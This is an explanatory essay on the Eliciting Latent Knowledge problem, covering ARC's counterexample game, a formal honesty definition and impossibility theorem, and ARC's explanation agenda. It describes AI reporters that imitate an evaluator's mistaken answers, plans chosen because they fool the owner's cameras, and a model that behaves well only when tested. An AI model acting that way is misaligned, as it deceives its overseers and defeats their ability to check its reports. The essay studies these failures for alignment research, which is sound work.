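If someone gave Christiano and colleagues a powerful AI and very little time to prepare, they would use many of the ideas they reject. They would train a variety of reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if even one reporter's output indicated tampering. They think a reporter that did well in training is most likely to fail by giving the answer a person would have given, so one report of tampering should count for more than many reports of none. This reasoning fails if anyone rewards the reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with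 each other.

The third premise was about the methods available in December 2021, and even then it wasn't quite true. Christiano and colleagues describe several approaches that they find more promising and have no clear counterexamples to. One builds on the penalties for slow or inconsistent reporters. With better penalties, a bad reporter might have to contain a direct translator, combined with tricks for answering quickly. People would then try to learn them as separate pieces and discard the tricks. Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible, but less than 50% likely, that anyone could improve the penalties enough for this.

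These approaches are also more complicated and less concrete than the ones ARC rejects. A method can lack a clear counterexample because nobody has said exactly what the method is, so the third premise is safer if it covers only methods precise enough to attack.

### When the breaker runs out of cases

One clear case where a method fails is enough to show that it doesn't always work. But if the breaker tries a thousand cases and finds no failure, the method might still fail on the next one.

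Failed attacks still count for something. How much they count depends on how good the breaker is. Suppose you think a new method has probability p of having no clear failures, and that the breaker would find a failure with probability q if there was one. If the breaker finds nothing, the probability that the method has no clear failures rises to

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Here are the results for a method that starts with a 10% chance:

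| Chance that the breaker would find an existing failure | Chance that the method has none, after the breaker finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Nobody knows q, though researchers could estimate it by giving a breaker some methods whose failures other people have already found. But a breaker who quickly finds the failures of simple methods may do much worse with a complicated one. Adding a second breaker doesn't help much if both have learned to look for the same kind of human simulator.

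ARC has deliberately left at least one kind of case for later. While making a forecast, a predictor might train a small model, for example to simulate the objects in the room more quickly. This inner model could have latent knowledge too, and a reporter would have to solve a small version of ELK to get at it. The reporter might instead get from the inner model the answers that people would give. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea how hard this problem will be. A method could therefore survive every attack involving an ordinary Bayes net and still clearly fail on a case of this kind.

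The researchers hope the game will end with either a method that seems to work on paper and is ready to test in practice, or a case that defeats every method they can think of and makes them doubt that ELK is possible. Surviving every known case would make a method ready to test, but it wouldn't be enough reason to trust the method with anything important.

### When the harm is clear but the knowledge isn't

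Suppose that a method has no clear failures, not even one that the breaker missed. It may still give bad answers in border cases. Whether this is dangerous depends on what makes them border cases.

In some cases, the right answer is unclear. ARC's argument that narrow questions are enough covers many of these, because a planner can avoid futures where there is doubt.

In other cases, the right answer is clear, and people disagree only about whether the predictor knew it. For example, the diamond is in the thief's car, but the predictor may have stored that fact without using it, or may not have worked it out yet when the reporter read its computation. The reporter answers that the diamond is safe. A planner that avoids doubtful outcomes would not avoid this one, because the diamond's location is not in doubt, and the owner loses the diamond just as she would in a clear case.

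A search could make such cases common even if they are very rare among possible plans. Suppose the vault's search covers a million plans, and ten of them are like this. If those ten produce the best-looking footage, the search will choose one of them. That could happen, because a fake can look better on camera than a real diamond in a building full of guards and smoke. ARC counts one rare failure against a method when the predictor clearly knows, so it would be odd to treat rarity as reassuring when the theft is just as real and only the predictor's knowledge is in dispute.

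ARC can reply that a stricter standard would reject methods for a fault in the predictor. That seems right for judging methods, but a method that meets ARC's standard could still be unsafe to use. To show that it is safe, ARC needs another premise, perhaps that whenever a plan does obvious harm, the predictor clearly knows about it. Demski's conjecture that harmful plans rely on knowledge a reporter could extract would establish part of this premise, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The plans that fool the predictor as well as the owner are evidence against the full premise.

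ARC says only that such a method "may be" good enough, and with this much missing, the hedge matters.

### A definition of honesty

Definitions become more useful for making claims about every method of a certain kind, including methods nobody has proposed yet. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to make such a claim in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define beliefs and honesty but treat knowledge in a common-sense way.

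They describe the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the AI's answer, and another is the score that training assigns to it. (They call the AI an agent, but their results also cover systems that only answer questions.) One version of the network describes how the world really works, and another describes how the agent thinks it works. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities in its own version, given what it has observed.

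Suppose someone asks about a variable Y, and the agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the agent's beliefs:

P_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible y′.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who can't see whether a player is offside. His linesmen are right 99% of the time, so he repeats what they tell him. If they are wrong, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that someone has bribed his linesmen. When he ignores their correct report that a player is onside and calls the player offside, he is also being honest.

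Developers can't reward honesty directly because they can't read the agent's beliefs, but they can reward true answers when they can check them. The paper proves that rewarding true answers is the same as rewarding honesty if the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations settle the answer. It measures capability by regret, the score the agent loses compared with the best policy. Building on earlier work by Richens and Everitt, the paper shows that the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most some multiple of its regret.

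Suppose the multiple is 5 and the regret is 0.08, so no probability is off by more than 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. The observations settle the answer, so the correct answer has a true probability of 1 and the agent must give it at least 0.6. The agent's best guess is then correct, and the honest answer is true.

The definitions rely on some strong assumptions:

- The agent's network contains the same variables as the real one, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
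- The agent makes no mistakes about what it observes.
- For some of the results, the answer affects nothing except the score.

The first assumption sets aside the possibility that the predictor and the person divide up the world differently, which is the subject of most of ARC's report.

### What the definition makes provable

In training, an evaluator (a person or another machine) scores each answer against its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the evaluator's answers an "evaluation simulator", a more general name for the human simulator.

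Their first result is about evaluators who make mistakes in training. Random mistakes needn't matter, because if 10% of the owner's labels are wrong at random, the true answer is still the most likely to match. But suppose she mistakes good glass copies for diamonds 80% of the time. For those copies, "diamond" will match her label four times as often as the honest answer, so every agent that gets the best possible score will call them diamonds.

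Christiano and colleagues had anticipated this problem and suggested several remedies. One is to penalise an answer only if people are confident that another answer is better. Another is to have an AI critic point out how people might be mistaken, so that people don't judge doubtful cases. Third, if the honest reporter can learn from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. The first two remedies are meant to remove mistakes that an agent could learn. The third assumes that training won't fit the last few errors, whereas the theorem is about agents that get the best possible score.

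The impossibility theorem is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Consider two goals. One is to give the answer most likely to be true. The other is to give the same answer as the evaluator.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and the two goals require different answers.
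4. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere gets a perfect score in training and then repeats the evaluator's mistake.
5. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that do perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

In the paper's example, an AI judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels simple programs without mistakes. The AI may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to predict the engineer's labels. These two methods would give different answers for a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

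The argument is very close to ARC's first round with the SmartVault, and it depends mostly on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either one. Given this definition, the conclusion follows almost immediately once the evaluation simulator has a perfect training score.

The proof still adds generality by applying to any evaluator and any indifferent strategy, so nobody has to find a new story for each one. It also shows that the failure doesn't require strange concepts. In ARC's first round, the predictor and the person reason with different Bayes nets, but in the theorem they share every variable and the evaluator gets some of the answers wrong.

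The title overstates the result, because the theorem shows only that such a strategy can't guarantee honesty, not how often training would produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem also doesn't apply if the evaluator would never be wrong, in training or outside it, or if the strategy has some basis for favoring honest agents over others with the same score. Penalizing slow reporters is an attempt to provide that basis. Friedl and colleagues hope that other researchers will use interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, to provide feedback based on more than the agent's answers.

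### Where the definition and the clear cases differ

The theorem doesn't replace ARC's collection of clear cases, because the two cover different ground.

| Case | With Friedl and colleagues' definitions | With ARC's judgement of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training uses only questions that people can answer, and the reporter later misses a hidden theft | The theorem applies if the diamond's location is one of the shared variables | Clear failure |
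| Training also penalises complicated or slow reporters | The theorem doesn't apply if the penalty favours one reporter | Clear failure in the Game of Life, though ARC is less sure about speed |
| The reporter calls a boat a D in the Game of Life | The definition doesn't apply until somebody says which cells make up a D | Clear failure |
| The predictor is 51% sure that the diamond is gone, and the reporter says it is safe | Dishonest | Border case |

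In the second and third rows, informal judgement goes beyond what the proof establishes. Somebody could add a variable for D to the predictor's network and define it by a pattern of cells, but they would then be choosing the translation themselves, which is the hard part of the problem. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and ask what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question.

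In the last row, the definition is stricter than ARC's requirement, which is only that the reporter avoid answers it unambiguously knows to be worse. A definition needs a cutoff, and this one sets it at the most probable answer.

The definition can give odd results. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, a 30% chance that it is in the thief's car and a 30% chance that it is in his house. If the owner asks "Where is the diamond?", the honest answer is "In the vault", because no other single place is more likely. If she asks "Is the diamond in the vault?", the honest answer is "No", because there is a 60% chance that it isn't. Both answers are correct by the definition, but an owner who asked only the first question would be misled into thinking that the diamond was probably in the vault.

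This doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only one situation in which the evaluator is wrong. But it would matter to anyone who used the definition to grade a real model, because the grade could depend on how the owner worded the question.

The definition also does little to help an experimenter find out what a real network believes. The theorems about beliefs apply to agents that do almost perfectly under a wide range of conditions, so their beliefs must be close to the truth. A network that does well on only some tasks might believe almost anything about the rest. Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether beliefs are internal representations or patterns of behaviour, and try not to take a side.

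### When ARC needed something more formal

ARC itself later looked for formal definitions, but it mainly tried to define "explanation". The idea was already present in 2021, when Christiano and colleagues noticed that the direct translator and the human simulator give consistent answers for different reasons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is consistent, while the human simulator searches for a consistent story that fits the observations. A training method that could tell these reasons apart could reward the direct translator.

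They were more excited about this approach than any other, but they couldn't define a reason. In their simple example, people expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will usually still be there after 11. If the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two, that connection is a short explanation of why its forecasts agree with people's expectations. Without such an explanation, someone would have to run the whole model many times to see whether they agree.

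The breaker could keep saying "it plainly knows about the theft" without defining knowledge, because people would hear the story and judge it. A builder who wants to reward the right reasons can't leave knowledge undefined, because the training program has to compute the reward millions of times without a person to judge each case.

In Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the plan for solving ELK has three parts:

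1. Turn informal, probabilistic arguments into a formal account of what an explanation is.
2. Find sufficiently specific explanations of the model's important behaviours.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a given explanation.

The Alignment Research Center considered all three very difficult and saw the second as the main risk. It started with a definition because, it argues, finding explanations becomes a well-posed search problem once "explanation" has a formal meaning.

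Matolcsi (2025) gives an insider's account of this in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of the plan, though he warns that he never fully understood how its leaders saw it. The plan was to search for explanations while the model trained, guided by a formula for how good each explanation was. No one would be able to understand the resulting explanations, so people couldn't fall back on judging them one at a time, as they had with stories about vaults.

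The formula has to settle questions that a person would hardly notice, such as which patterns in a model's behavior need explaining. When a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", there is nothing further to explain, because it is following its training text. But someone who also accepts "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" without explanation will never find out whether it behaves well only because it is being tested.

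Asking for deeper explanations everywhere causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A formula that rewards deep explanations could lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't know. The search might run out of compute before it reached anything dangerous.

ARC answered that an explanation needs to cover only as much as the model knows. The word "knows", which ARC had left undefined in 2021, would now be part of the algorithm. Matolcsi says he never understood how to make it operational. He worried that talk of what an AI "itself knows" might rest on a naive comparison with people and would make no sense for the tiny networks ARC was studying at the time.

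In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC commented on Matolcsi's post that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system and to treat only facts about the outside data as given. For example, if losing its queen makes a model much less likely to beat a particular opponent at chess, ARC should be able to work this out from the model's structure, more accurately than by playing a lot of games.

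For facts about the outside world, the commenter proposed learning everything needed to predict the model's loss. This should include at least everything the model could have learned about the world, so nobody would have to decide exactly what the model knows. The commenter felt fairly good about this part of the plan but said it had received less attention than the rest. ARC won't test this part until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.
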